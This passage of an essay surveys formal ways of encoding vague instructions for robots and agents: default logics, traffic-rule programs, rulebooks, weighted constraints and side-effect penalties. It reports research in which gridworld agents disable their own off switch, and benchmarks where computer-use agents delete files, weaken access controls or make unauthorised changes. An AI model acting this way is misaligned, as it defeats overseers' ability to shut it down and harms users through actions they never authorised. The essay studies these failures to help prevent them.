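- δ₃: neighbour_locked_out → help

A default is triggered if its premise is true. One triggered default overrides another if it has higher priority and their conclusions are incompatible. Suppose δ₂ ranks above δ₁ and she cannot paint while attending to the child. When the child falls, both defaults are triggered and δ₂ overrides δ₁, so she ought to attend to the child.

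If the neighbour locks himself out and nobody has ranked δ₃ against δ₁, there are two acceptable sets of conclusions, one in which she paints and one in which she helps. Horty developed two deontic logics for such cases. The review of *Reasons as Defaults* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that in one, an act is obligatory if at least one acceptable set supports it. She ought to paint and ought to help, so she faces a real dilemma. In the other, more cautious logic, only what all the sets support is obligatory. She ought to paint or help and may choose which, but she may not go for a walk instead.

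Horty also allows defaults that rank other defaults. A fourth default could put δ₃ above δ₁ if the neighbour has left a pan on the stove. Other defaults can exclude a reason without outweighing it. If the commander has told the helper to ignore this particular neighbour, she may have to disregard δ₃ however strong it is. The theory can therefore describe subtle reasoning about importance, provided that someone writes the defaults.

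### Rules that defeat other rules

Defeasible deontic logic is designed for computation, and researchers have used it to encode law. It has strict rules, whose conclusions always follow, and defeasible rules, which contrary evidence can defeat. It also has defeaters, which can block a conclusion but never establish one. When two rules conflict, a superiority relation records which one wins. If neither is superior, neither conclusion follows.

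Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues applied this logic to overtaking in the Australian state of Queensland, in a paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2023). Rule 140 forbids a driver to overtake unless he has a clear view of approaching traffic and can safely overtake the vehicle. With [F] for "forbidden" and [P] for "permitted", it becomes

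- r: ⇒ [F] overtake
- e: clear_view, can_safely_overtake ⇒ [P] overtake
- e > r

The first rule has no conditions, so it always applies. Suppose the car has a clear view and can overtake safely. The program looks for an applicable rule that permits overtaking and finds e. It then looks for applicable rules that forbid it and finds r. Because e is superior to r, e defeats r and the program concludes [P] overtake. If the program cannot establish that the car has a clear view, e does not apply, nothing defeats r, and overtaking is forbidden.

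The ranking e > r comes directly from the word "unless". The legislature decided which rule takes priority, and the programmer only had to copy that decision, but copying can still introduce errors. Rule 141 forbids overtaking on the left, with several exceptions, including one for a stationary vehicle that the driver can safely pass on that side. Bhuiyan and colleagues encode this exception with an atom from a different exception, which means "can be safely overtaken in a marked lane". On a street without lane markings, their program would forbid a driver to pass a stopped car on the left even when the law allows it.

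### Testing the Queensland rules

The logic handles exceptions, but its superiority relation does not define "safely" or "clear view". The researchers made each vague phrase an atom and hand-wrote database queries that use ordinary thresholds to decide whether it is true. For one of the atoms about safe overtaking, the program checks whether the car is at a safe distance and can safely change lanes, using formulas from earlier traffic research.

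To test the result, the team designed 40 overtaking manoeuvres in eight traffic scenarios. Each scenario had one clearly legal manoeuvre, one clearly illegal one and three near the program's thresholds. For example, if the program put the safe distance at 10 metres, a gap of 20 metres was clearly legal, a gap of one metre was clearly illegal, and gaps of nine and 11 metres were borderline. Eight driving instructors and 24 other drivers watched videos of the manoeuvres, and ten people judged each one.

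In the clear cases, people agreed with the program 84% of the time about whether the manoeuvre was legal, and 86% of the time about the reason when it was illegal. In the borderline cases, both figures were 59%. The researchers take this lower agreement as a good sign, because a rate near 50% suggests that the cases really were borderline.

A badly placed threshold would produce much the same numbers. Suppose most drivers think 15 metres is the shortest safe distance. They would call both nine and 11 metres illegal, agreeing with the program about half the time, and they would also agree with it about one metre and 20 metres. The test shows that the program is rarely absurd, but it can't show that its thresholds are in the right place. The researchers acknowledge that only the courts can interpret the rules with authority in Australia, so they had no official answers for comparison.

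### Rulebooks

The Queensland program classifies a manoeuvre as permitted or forbidden, but a car that cannot avoid a collision needs a way to identify the least bad outcome. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for this that the self-driving car company nuTonomy used.

A rule in a rulebook is a function r that assigns to each possible outcome a number, zero or more, for how badly the outcome violates the rule. A speed limit could be measured by how long the car exceeds it, and a rule against hurting people by the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to human bodies. The rulebook also ranks the rules. One rule can be above another, two can have equal rank, or the designer can leave them incomparable. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if

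for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

In other words, x may be worse on one rule only if it is better on a more important one.

Censi and colleagues give an example with an obstacle in the car's lane and four possible paths. For simplicity, three of the rules take only the values 0 and 1.

| Path | Blocked | Leaves lane | Too close to obstacle | Length |
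|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | longer than a |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | longer than b |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

The rule against getting blocked ranks highest and the rule about length ranks lowest. The two rules in the middle, about lane keeping and clearance, are incomparable, meaning neither ranks above the other. Path a is the worst because all the others do better on the top rule. Path c beats d because it is shorter. But b and c are incomparable, since b is worse on clearance, c is worse on lane keeping, and they do equally well on the top rule. The designer can leave that choice to whoever builds the car or rank the two middle rules, which makes b best if lane keeping ranks higher and c best if clearance does.

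Rulebooks can easily handle the spilt paint. If the designer measures the violation of "don't spill" by how long paint stays on the floor, fetching the mop reduces the violation, so the helper still has a reason to clean up after a spill. A low-ranked rule against fetching the mop keeps her from fetching it when there is no spill. The contrary-to-duty obligation is now part of how the violation is measured.

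The order of the rules can determine which vehicle a car hits. In one experiment, researchers made the planner register two non-existent vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second. At the braking rate they allowed, the car needed about 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane because that gave it more distance to brake. When avoiding a collision that was its own fault ranked above avoiding one caused by somebody else, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way.

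A drawback of the second ranking is that the car would accept a hard crash that was somebody else's fault to avoid a gentle bump that was its own, because a higher rule beats a lower one no matter how much each is violated. Similarly, if "avoid injury" simply ranks above "paint the shelf", the helper in the kitchen would never paint anything above her head, because standing on a chair is slightly risky. Numerical weights, which the next section covers, avoid this by letting a large gain on one rule make up for a small loss on another.

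Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, keeps the ranking but adds a threshold. The new violation of a rule is

max(ρ − γ, 0)

where ρ is the risk of violating it, for instance the average or worst-case violation, and γ is the amount of risk that the designer tolerates. All plans with a risk below γ count as equally safe, so the lower rules can choose among them. The helper may stand on a steady chair but not on a wobbling one. The designer has two more open parameters to fill in for each rule, a way to measure risk and a tolerance.

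### Rankings for different situations

The most detailed recent rulebook is in *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for self-driving cars built from 19 driving rules. There are more than 10³⁵ ways to order 19 rules, so *ScenicRules* sorts them into groups, such as safety, road compliance and passenger comfort, and ranks the groups.

These rankings depend on the situation. An ambulance on duty may need to put progress above road compliance and drive against traffic. A car with weak brakes should give more weight to keeping its distance. Chang and colleagues describe their ranking as a baseline that users can change.

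Given pairs of possible paths in 92 driving scenes, the baseline rulebook picked the path that people preferred 80.9% of the time. A model trained on such human judgements did so 82.3% of the time, and the typical individual matched the group's preference only about 84% of the time, so the rulebook was not far behind either.

A separate ranking for each scene raised the figure to about 86%. However, the program chose each ranking based on the human judgements for that scene. The gain is evidence that people's priorities vary with the circumstances, but a car in a new scene has no such judgements on which to base a ranking.

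In one scene, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The baseline ranking favours a sudden lane change to keep the distance, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Chang and colleagues suggest that a future rulebook could distinguish who is responsible for a violation, as Censi and colleagues had already done for collisions. Chang's group noticed the need for this only because people had disagreed with the ranking.

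### Something on no list

Now suppose the neighbour's parrot flies in through the open kitchen window while the helper is painting, and the cat has seen it. Most people would stop painting for a minute to shut the cat out. The designers of the helper's robot replacement ranked fires, injuries, locked-out neighbours and sales calls, but did not anticipate this case.

In Horty's logic, the parrot triggers no default and so is not a reason for anything. No default opposes the default to paint, so the robot ought to go on painting. A program for defeasible deontic logic reaches the same conclusion because it finds a rule for painting and none against it. In a rulebook, two outcomes with the same value on every rule are equivalent. If no rule measures harm to parrots, the parrot's death does not affect how outcomes are ranked, and the robot keeps painting because that gets the shelf done sooner.

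If the designers list a neighbour but forget the ranking, Horty's logic produces two acceptable sets of conclusions, defeasible deontic logic produces no conclusion, and the rulebook leaves the outcomes incomparable. A program could detect any of these results and ask the commander. But with the parrot, as with McCarthy's leaking boat, the robot has no sign that anything is missing.

The Queensland car is safer in this respect because its default is a prohibition. If the car lacks a fact, it stays behind the other vehicle. "Keep painting unless something more important comes up" has the opposite default, so the robot keeps painting the shelf when something happens that it doesn't recognise. A designer could reverse the default and have the robot stop for everything unfamiliar, but a kitchen has so many unfamiliar things that the robot might never finish the shelf.

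Adding a parrot rule afterwards is also risky, because it can change preferences the robot already had. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule at the very bottom of a rulebook preserves all existing strict preferences, but this is not generally guaranteed for a rule placed higher up. The parrot rule has to go above the shelf rule, as does anything else the commander would call "more important", so the designer has to check again which outcomes the robot prefers.

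Another option is a catch-all rule at the top of the ranking. French road law has a similar exception, requiring vehicles to keep to the roadway "except in case of absolute emergency" (quoted in Morignot and Nashashibi, 2012, *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance*). In a formal version, absolute_emergency would be another undefined atom, like valid_reason.

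Their own example suggests that even this broad phrase is too narrow for what drivers do. A car is stuck in a lane between a continuous line and a pavement. After waiting a while, a human driver might check that the opposite lane is clear and cross the line. The situation is hardly an absolute emergency, but most people would consider crossing sensible.

### A general theory of what matters

A better reply is that the designers should have ranked values instead of events. A rule about animals covers parrots, and "prevent serious harm to animals" can rank above "finish decorating on time". The violation measures in rulebooks already work this way to some extent. For example, a rule about the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies covers a person on a unicycle, even though no engineer listed unicycles.

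Engineers also tend to have general values in mind when they rank particular rules. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ranks one traffic rule first because it helps to avoid collisions, another second because it keeps traffic orderly and prevents dangerous overtaking, and a third rule last because it mainly affects efficiency. Someone who knew these reasons could probably rank a fourth rule correctly.

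The parrot example shows how much such a theory can do, and most of the objections to it concern details. The robot has to know that cats attack birds, which is a fact and not a value. The theory also needs a measure of harm, so that the robot does not climb down to save every moth. These are hard engineering problems, but they do not obviously require anything from the person who gave the order.

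Wongpiromsarn gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of two incomparable rules, so the ranking doesn't settle a conflict between them. If the parrot is tearing up the commander's passport, someone still has to decide which matters more, and a vet may decide differently from someone who needs the passport for a flight.

Who should rank the duties depends partly on who is affected. On the road, other people bear much of the risk, so letting each passenger choose a ranking would be odd. Censi and colleagues think that national and global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability after a public debate, and that manufacturers could settle the rest. Their company's rulebook had about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring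 farm animals. They put human safety first but regarded the order of the other groups of rules as open to discussion.

Most interruptions in a kitchen affect the commander more than anyone else. When an unfamiliar number calls, one commander may want the helper to ignore it, while another is waiting to hear from a hospital. If a courier brings a parcel that will go back to the depot unless somebody signs for it, some commanders would want the helper to stop work and sign, and others would be annoyed if she did. A theory based on what most people prefer would be right about most commanders but could be wrong about the one the helper works for.

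The commander's preferences don't fully determine what counts as more important either. If the child falls on the stairs, the helper should stop even if the commander cares only about his shelf. By adding "unless something more important comes up", he accepts that other people have claims on her time, so the phrase covers more than what is important to him. The general theory therefore works best for serious dangers, where nearly everyone agrees and the commander's opinion hardly matters. A helper is likely to meet far more cases like the parcel, the phone call and the neighbour without a key, where the theory is weakest.

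The robot could ask its commander in such cases. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a planner that first looks for a path that satisfies all its specifications. If it finds none, a second planner looks for the path that violates them least, in order of priority. The paper recommends that a safety operator or an automated checker approve that path, because the car would be breaking rules on purpose. A kitchen robot with the same design would call the commander if the child and the neighbour both needed help at once. Unless someone had written a specification about parcels, it would not call him about the parcel, because it could keep painting without violating anything.

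## "Don't make a mess": soft constraints and penalties for side effects

A strict ranking of rules keeps the robot off the chair, however small the risk of a fall. Soft constraints let it trade a small risk for a finished shelf. A soft constraint is a requirement that the robot may break at a cost, and the robot looks for the plan with the lowest total cost:

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ measures how badly a plan violates constraint i, and the weight wᵢ is the price of each unit of violation.

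### A weight that reverses the plan

Suppose the robot can paint the shelf in 40 minutes over a bare floor, leaving 12 drips on the tiles. If it lays newspaper first, it needs 50 minutes and leaves two drips where the sheets don't meet. The robot minimizes the time in minutes plus a penalty of w for each drip.

| Weight of a drip (w) | Bare floor | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 + 6 = 46 | 50 + 1 = 51 |
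| 2 | 40 + 24 = 64 | 50 + 4 = 54 |

With the lower weight the robot paints over the bare floor, and with the higher one it lays newspaper first. The two plans score the same at w = 1. The weight sets how many minutes it is worth spending to prevent one drip, and "don't make a mess" does not specify that number. A commander about to rip out the tiles may not want to spend even a minute protecting them, while one selling the flat next week may happily spend an hour. The sum also treats the twelfth drip as being as bad as the first, although one more drip hardly matters once somebody has to mop the floor anyway.

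Weights also let the robot trade the risk of serious harm against time. If the penalty for an injury equals the penalty for 100,000 minutes of delay, the robot will take a one-in-10,000 chance of injuring someone to save 11 minutes.

Almagor and colleagues, who added discounting for delay to LTL, also built a logic for weights called LTL[F]. The F in its name stands for a set of functions that the designer chooses, not for the operator "eventually". Each function takes one or more values between 0 and 1 and returns another. A useful one is the weighted average:

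x ⊕λ y = λx + (1 − λ)y

In one of their examples, a system has to grant requests, and the formula is G(request → (grant ⊕λ X grant)) with λ = 3/4. The system scores 1 if it grants every request at once and keeps the grant for a second step, 3/4 if its grants last only for the first step, and 1/4 if they come a step late.

For the shelf, let *quick* mean that the robot finishes within 45 minutes and *clean* that it leaves at most five drips. The formula quick ⊕λ clean assigns a value of λ to painting over the bare floor and 1 − λ to using newspaper, so the better plan changes at λ = 1/2. Besides λ, the formula now depends on the thresholds that define the two atoms, 45 minutes and five drips.

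Averages made discounted LTL undecidable, but LTL[F] remains decidable with them because a formula of length n has at most 2ⁿ possible values. Checking a system stays in the same complexity class as for ordinary LTL, as long as the functions are easy enough to compute. Almagor and colleagues also prove that for any LTL[F] formula and any range of scores, some ordinary LTL formula is true exactly when the score falls in that range, though the LTL formula may be exponentially longer. LTL[F] is thus a compact way to score behaviour that LTL could already describe. The user sets the scores according to how important they consider each part.

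### Doing as much of the task as possible

A commander who doesn't want to choose weights might tell the robot to do as much as it can. Lahijanian, Maly and colleagues (2016), in *Iterative Temporal Planning in Uncertain Environments with Partial Satisfaction Guarantees*, show that even this leaves something open. Their robot is a janitor in an office with five rooms, and it finds out which doors are closed only as it moves around. Its safety requirements, such as keeping out of a demonstration area in the lobby, are hard constraints. Its tasks are soft. Here are three possible instructions, with the rooms numbered 0 to 4:

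- Water the plants and fetch the cabinet key in room 0, switch off the coffee machine in room 1 and clean the blackboard in room 2, in any order. Then collect a duster from the cabinet in room 4 and dust the desk in room 3.
- Do the same, but organise the desk as well as dusting it.
- Empty the bins in rooms 0, 1 and 2, in any order, and take the rubbish to the chute in room 4. Then organise the desk in room 3.

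If the atoms record only which room the robot is in, all three become the same formula:

(¬(r₃ ∨ r₄) U r₀) ∧ (¬(r₃ ∨ r₄) U r₁) ∧ (¬(r₃ ∨ r₄) U r₂) ∧ (¬r₃ U (r₄ ∧ X F r₃))

Suppose the doors of rooms 0 and 4 are closed. Under the first instruction, the robot should deal with the coffee machine and the blackboard but skip the desk, because it has no duster. Under the second, it should also go to the desk, which it can organise without a duster. Under the third, it should only organise the desk, since there is no point in collecting rubbish it can't throw away.

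Lahijanian and colleagues provide a planning method for each case. The "conservative" method keeps to the stated order and gets as close to completion as it can, measured by the number of steps that remain. The "moderate" method skips only impossible tasks. The "aggressive" method may also skip possible tasks to reach the end of the list. The user picks the method that suits his "(unexpressed) intentions". If he picked the conservative method for the third instruction, the robot would empty two bins and end up still holding the rubbish.

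More detailed atoms would distinguish the three instructions, but someone would still have to add that dusting requires a duster and organising does not, and that a bin is not worth emptying if the chute is out of reach.

Son, Pontelli and Baral (2012), in *A Non-Monotonic Goal Specification Language for Planning with Preferences*, treat each preference as a default. They accept a plan if no other plan satisfies the same preferences and at least one more. A traveller from New York to San Francisco who wants both the fastest and the cheapest journey can therefore take either. But a flight that takes ten minutes longer than the fastest and costs a dollar more than the cheapest satisfies neither preference, so the method rejects it, although many travellers would choose it. A weighted sum could select that flight, given a rate of exchange between minutes and dollars.

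### Penalizing change in general

These methods all start from a list of requirements, but "mess" can refer to many outcomes, including drips, flour, broken vases and a brush rinsed in the fish tank. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) considers instructions of the form "perform task X but avoid side effects to the extent possible". This wording does not list any side effects, and "to the extent possible" is an escape clause of the kind INCOSE bans.

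In the late 2010s several researchers tried to do without a list by penalizing change itself. They worked in reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form of such a penalty. At each step t the agent receives

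r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where r is the reward for the task, sₜ is the state of the world and aₜ is the agent's action. The state s′ is a baseline for comparison, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β scales the penalty.

Two of their examples show what the scale is for. An agent crossing a room could break a vase by taking the shortest path, and an agent making an omelette must break eggs. Both changes are irreversible. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by the shortest path but not the large reward for the omelette.

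### Choosing a baseline

The agent's starting state is the obvious baseline for measuring side effects, but it works badly when other things in the environment are changing too. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds (small test environments made of squares), a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry person, and once he eats it, the starting state can't be restored. With this baseline, agents using either of the paper's two main deviation measures took the sushi off the belt to stop him eating it, although they could have reached their goal just as quickly without touching it.

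Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted avoids this mistake, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it creates another in a second gridworld, where the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Many versions of the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt.

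A third baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent receives a single penalty for moving the vase, at the step when it moves it, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. Since some actions cause damage only later, the program also simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing afterward. Putting a vase on the belt therefore incurs a penalty even though the vase is still whole.

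This baseline depends on inaction being harmless. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car on a winding road crashes if its driver does nothing, so an agent at the wheel would incur no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. They suggest following the road as a better baseline but see no easy way to define one for every task.

### Relative reachability

The deviation measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose is based on what the agent can still bring about. Let R(x; y) be γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from state x to state y and γ is at most 1. If it can't get there at all, R is 0. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all states s in the set S:

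d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

Suppose a room contains vases and γ = 1. If the agent breaks one, it can never again reach the half of all states in which that vase is intact, so the deviation is 0.5. Breaking a second vase halves the reachable states again and raises the deviation to 0.75, and after k vases it is 1 − 1/2ᵏ. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives 1 for any number of broken vases. Relative reachability does better, but not by much if there are a hundred vases, because breaking the first ten incurs 99.9% of the maximum penalty and breaking the other 90 adds almost nothing.

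The simpler measure failed in a gridworld with a box in the agent's way. It gave the maximum penalty both for pushing the box to the right and for pushing it into a corner, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box and can't undo either move. Relative reachability gave the corner a higher penalty, since a box in a corner stays there, so the agent took the slightly longer and safer route.

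However, much of what people call mess is reversible. With γ = 1, flour that the robot can sweep up incurs no penalty, regardless of the amount. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps of sweeping, the clean states lose about a tenth of their reachability. Baking makes every state with raw dough permanently unreachable. By this measure, baking the loaf may well be a bigger disturbance than spilling the flour, and the robot bakes only because it is rewarded for the loaf.

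The agents in these tests also had help from the researchers, who used the designer's true preferences to tune the penalty's scale, β. For each penalty and gridworld, they tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a performance function that the agent could not see. This function represented the designer's preferences, including the wish that the box stay out of the corner, although the penalty itself did not mention boxes.

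### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with achievable goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which have nothing to do with the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect from Rᵢ if it took action a in state s and then pursued Rᵢ as well as possible, with later rewards discounted. With ∅ for doing nothing, the definitions are

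PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where R is the reward for the task. The idea is that breaking expensive factory equipment gets in the way of a great many goals, probably including the one the designers should have specified. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue other goals is then likely to keep its ability to pursue the right one.

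Turner and colleagues tested this in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person or disabling its own off switch. It also had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back, and leave alone a pallet moving towards a person. They then changed one design choice at a time.

| Version | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
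| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Starting-state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Never-acted baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Penalty for losses only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Full method | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |

The off switch explains why the penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that does nothing will be shut down and can then achieve nothing. Disabling the switch is a gain by comparison, so a penalty for losses alone would not deter the agent. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can discourage an agent from making changes that people would welcome. The full method also relied on a perfect model of the gridworld. A version that learned without one, and looked only one step ahead, failed the off-switch test.

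The most surprising result is that Turner and colleagues could generate the auxiliary rewards at random, with no information about what anyone wanted, and five were enough in the crate test. This is the best evidence in this literature that a machine can avoid some damage without being told what damage is. But a gridworld has few states, and its designers had already left out almost everything that doesn't matter. In a real kitchen, a random reward would be as likely to concern the position of a crumb as the survival of the fish. For more complex settings, Turner and colleagues suggest first training the agent on related tasks, such as handling vases and cleaning, and using those as the auxiliary goals. Avoiding messes would then depend on someone having already taught the agent what clean means.

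The value of λ also affects whether the agent finishes its task. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal, so PENALTY equals SCALE and the agent receives 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, this reward is negative and the agent never finishes. The designers used 0.67. They suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, which requires a person to judge what is useful and to stop lowering λ before the agent does harm.

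### Flour on the worktop, flour on the carpet

Suppose the commander tells a robot to bake bread and not to make a mess. He expects flour on the worktop, because bakers dust it to keep the dough from sticking, but he would call flour on the carpet a mess.

The robot could keep the worktop clean by kneading the dough inside a plastic bag, which takes three minutes longer than kneading it on the worktop. It could keep the carpet clean by carrying the open bag of flour round it instead of across it, which takes four minutes longer. Suppose that each shortcut spills five grams and that the flour is equally easy to remove, so the deviation d is the same. If the reward falls by one for every minute, the robot takes a shortcut whenever the minutes saved exceed βd. The commander wants the robot to flour the worktop but walk round the carpet. The first requires βd to be less than three and the second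 requires it to be more than four, so no β produces both.

A program could adjust the penalty's scale, λ, while it runs. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends Turner and colleagues' penalty to other scoring functions and adjusts λ in this way, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The designer no longer has to guess λ, but needs a way to recognise an undesirable outcome, and a single scale would still treat both spills alike.

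Carpets are usually harder to clean than worktops, so flour on each is not an equal physical change, and a discounted measure would capture the difference. But flour on the hall tiles wipes off as easily as flour on the worktop, and it is still a mess. The time also matters, because flour on the worktop is part of baking at four o'clock but a mess at seven, when the commander wants to lay out supper.

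The two spills differ in what he expects. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), a review of the field, includes expectation in its definition of negative side effects, which occur when an agent alters features "that the user does not expect or desire to be changed". Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, since people value some states much more than others. A higher weight on clean carpets would make the robot behave correctly, and that weight would reflect what the commander thinks about carpets.

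### Leaving other people able to act

A mess is often a nuisance because it gets in somebody's way. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) therefore measure what a plan stops others from doing, and compare this approach with the simpler aim of changing as few facts as possible.

In their main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter an oily square. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The score of a plan is

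Σ w(G, i) · [agent i can no longer achieve goal G]

where the sum runs over a list of goals and the agents who might have them, and the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. With all weights set to 1, driving straight to the factory scores 3. The truck can clean up to three squares, and a plan that uses this ability well scores 1.

Minimizing the number of changed facts cut the changes from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three of the animals' goals. A planner that directly minimized the score blocked only one goal, though it took 38 seconds instead of half a second. Klassen and colleagues also define the stricter aim of leaving others able to carry out their existing plans. If the raccoon has to find a new route to the fountain, it can still achieve its goal, but not by its original plan.

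The method covers a case that the earlier penalties miss. A tall robot that puts a screwdriver on a high shelf can still reach it, so the robot's own abilities hardly change, but a shorter person can't. The method also replaces a vague number with a more meaningful one, because the weight w(G, i) can be the probability that i will act next and will want G, which someone who knows the household could estimate.

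The designer would have to write the list of goals first. Klassen and colleagues mention flatmates who share a kitchen and each cook alone. Flour on the worktop hinders the next cook, while flour on the carpet doesn't stop anybody from cooking, eating or sitting down. If the list contains only goals like these, the method treats the worktop as the more serious problem. The designer can add "receive guests in a presentable living room", but will think of it only if he knows that people mind dirty carpets. Klassen and colleagues also mention other limits. The planner considers what others can do immediately after the robot has finished, not while it is working or much later, and its vocabulary must distinguish a broken vase from a whole one.

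### Reading a room

The places where people live contain evidence of what they want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that uses this evidence. In one example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. The robot can see that the vase is intact even though Alice has been walking around the room, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

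The program describes Alice's preferences by a list of weights, θ, with one weight for each feature of the room, such as the number of broken vases. It assumes that she nearly always takes the best action when a lot depends on it and acts almost at random when little does. It then asks how probable the present state s₀ would be under different preferences:

p(s₀ | θ) = the sum of p(past | θ) over all pasts that end in s₀

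The θ that makes s₀ most probable is the estimate of what Alice wants. The program adds it to the task reward, using another scaling factor to balance the two.

Shah and colleagues compared this with two penalties for change. In one test, a toy train runs round a track. A penalty for any difference from the starting state led the robot to break the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. The other penalty, relative reachability, avoided that but failed when the train needed a new battery, because using up a battery is irreversible. Shah and colleagues' program inferred from the running train and one missing battery that Alice wanted the train to run, so it delivered the second battery. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, which fitted the evidence equally well.

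The program did worse when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The intact vase was then no evidence that she had taken care to avoid it, and the robot walked straight through it. The program did better when it did not know where Alice had started, because some of her possible routes then went past the vase. In another test, it saw two apples in a basket that had been empty, inferred that Alice wanted more, and picked them, as the test required. This kind of inference can go too far in a real house, where a robot may carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one it was given.

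*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) illustrates the same idea with the example of a carpet. If people could have walked across the carpet and it is still pristine, they must have chosen to avoid it, and the robot should do the same. This inference depends on the robot having an accurate account of the past, because a carpet laid that morning could be pristine without anyone having avoided it.

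The same reasoning can partly distinguish the two spills of flour. When the robot arrives, the worktop and the carpet are both clean, which by itself suggests that Alice wants no flour on either. But if there is a home-made loaf in the bread bin and the robot knows how people make bread, it can infer that the worktop was almost certainly floury at some point and the carpet probably wasn't. By working out what Alice was trying to do, it can conclude that she accepts flour on the worktop but not on the carpet. Shah and colleagues' program had only hand-coded features and a complete description of how the gridworld behaves, so it was far from being able to do this in a kitchen.

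Later systems learn from richer evidence. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), a household agent receives a few recordings of earlier behaviour and an instruction such as "Prepare an apple", which does not specify how. The agent looks for the preference that is most probable given the recordings, the instruction and the current surroundings. One recording is not enough, because it may show several habits, only some of which are relevant to apples.

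### Side effects of today's agents

Language models that operate computers now cause side effects in ordinary work. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents for "harmful success", in which an agent completes a harmless task but also deletes unrelated files, weakens access controls or corrupts data. Nobody has tricked the agent, and the user may not check for damage because the task is done.

The older penalties would catch only some of this. Relative reachability penalizes deleting the only copy of a file, because that is irreversible, but not weakening an access control, which the agent can restore with one command. A planner that only preserves what others can do would also allow the weakened control, because it takes nothing away from anyone and lets more people read the salary files.

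*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) treats changes the user did not authorise as side effects. Its test, SABench, has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, a program checks the record of the agent's actions for both success and unauthorised changes. Eleven leading models attempted every task and caused collateral damage in 15.2% of runs, for instance by changing the wrong item or writing to someone the user had not meant to contact. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% still included an unauthorised change.

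The damage was concentrated in tasks with an ambiguous request, where the rate was 38.8%, compared with an average of 8.4% for the other kinds of trap. Measuring change would help little in such cases. If a user asks an agent to cancel the meeting with Anna and the calendar shows two, cancelling either one changes the calendar by the same amount.

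## "Reasonable": standards that refer to what a sensible person would do

A sensible assistant who found two meetings with Anna in the calendar would ask which one to cancel. Courts have long used an imaginary sensible person as a standard. In a negligence case, a jury compares what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. A commander could likewise tell a machine to take reasonable care, or to finish within a reasonable time, without listing exceptions, drawing a curve or setting a penalty.

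### Rules and standards

"Drive at no more than 50 km/h" is a rule, a norm with fixed conditions, and STL can express it as G(speed ≤ 50). "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, which means someone has to judge how it applies in each case. On a dry, empty road 60 may be reasonable, but in thick fog outside a school even 30 may be too fast.

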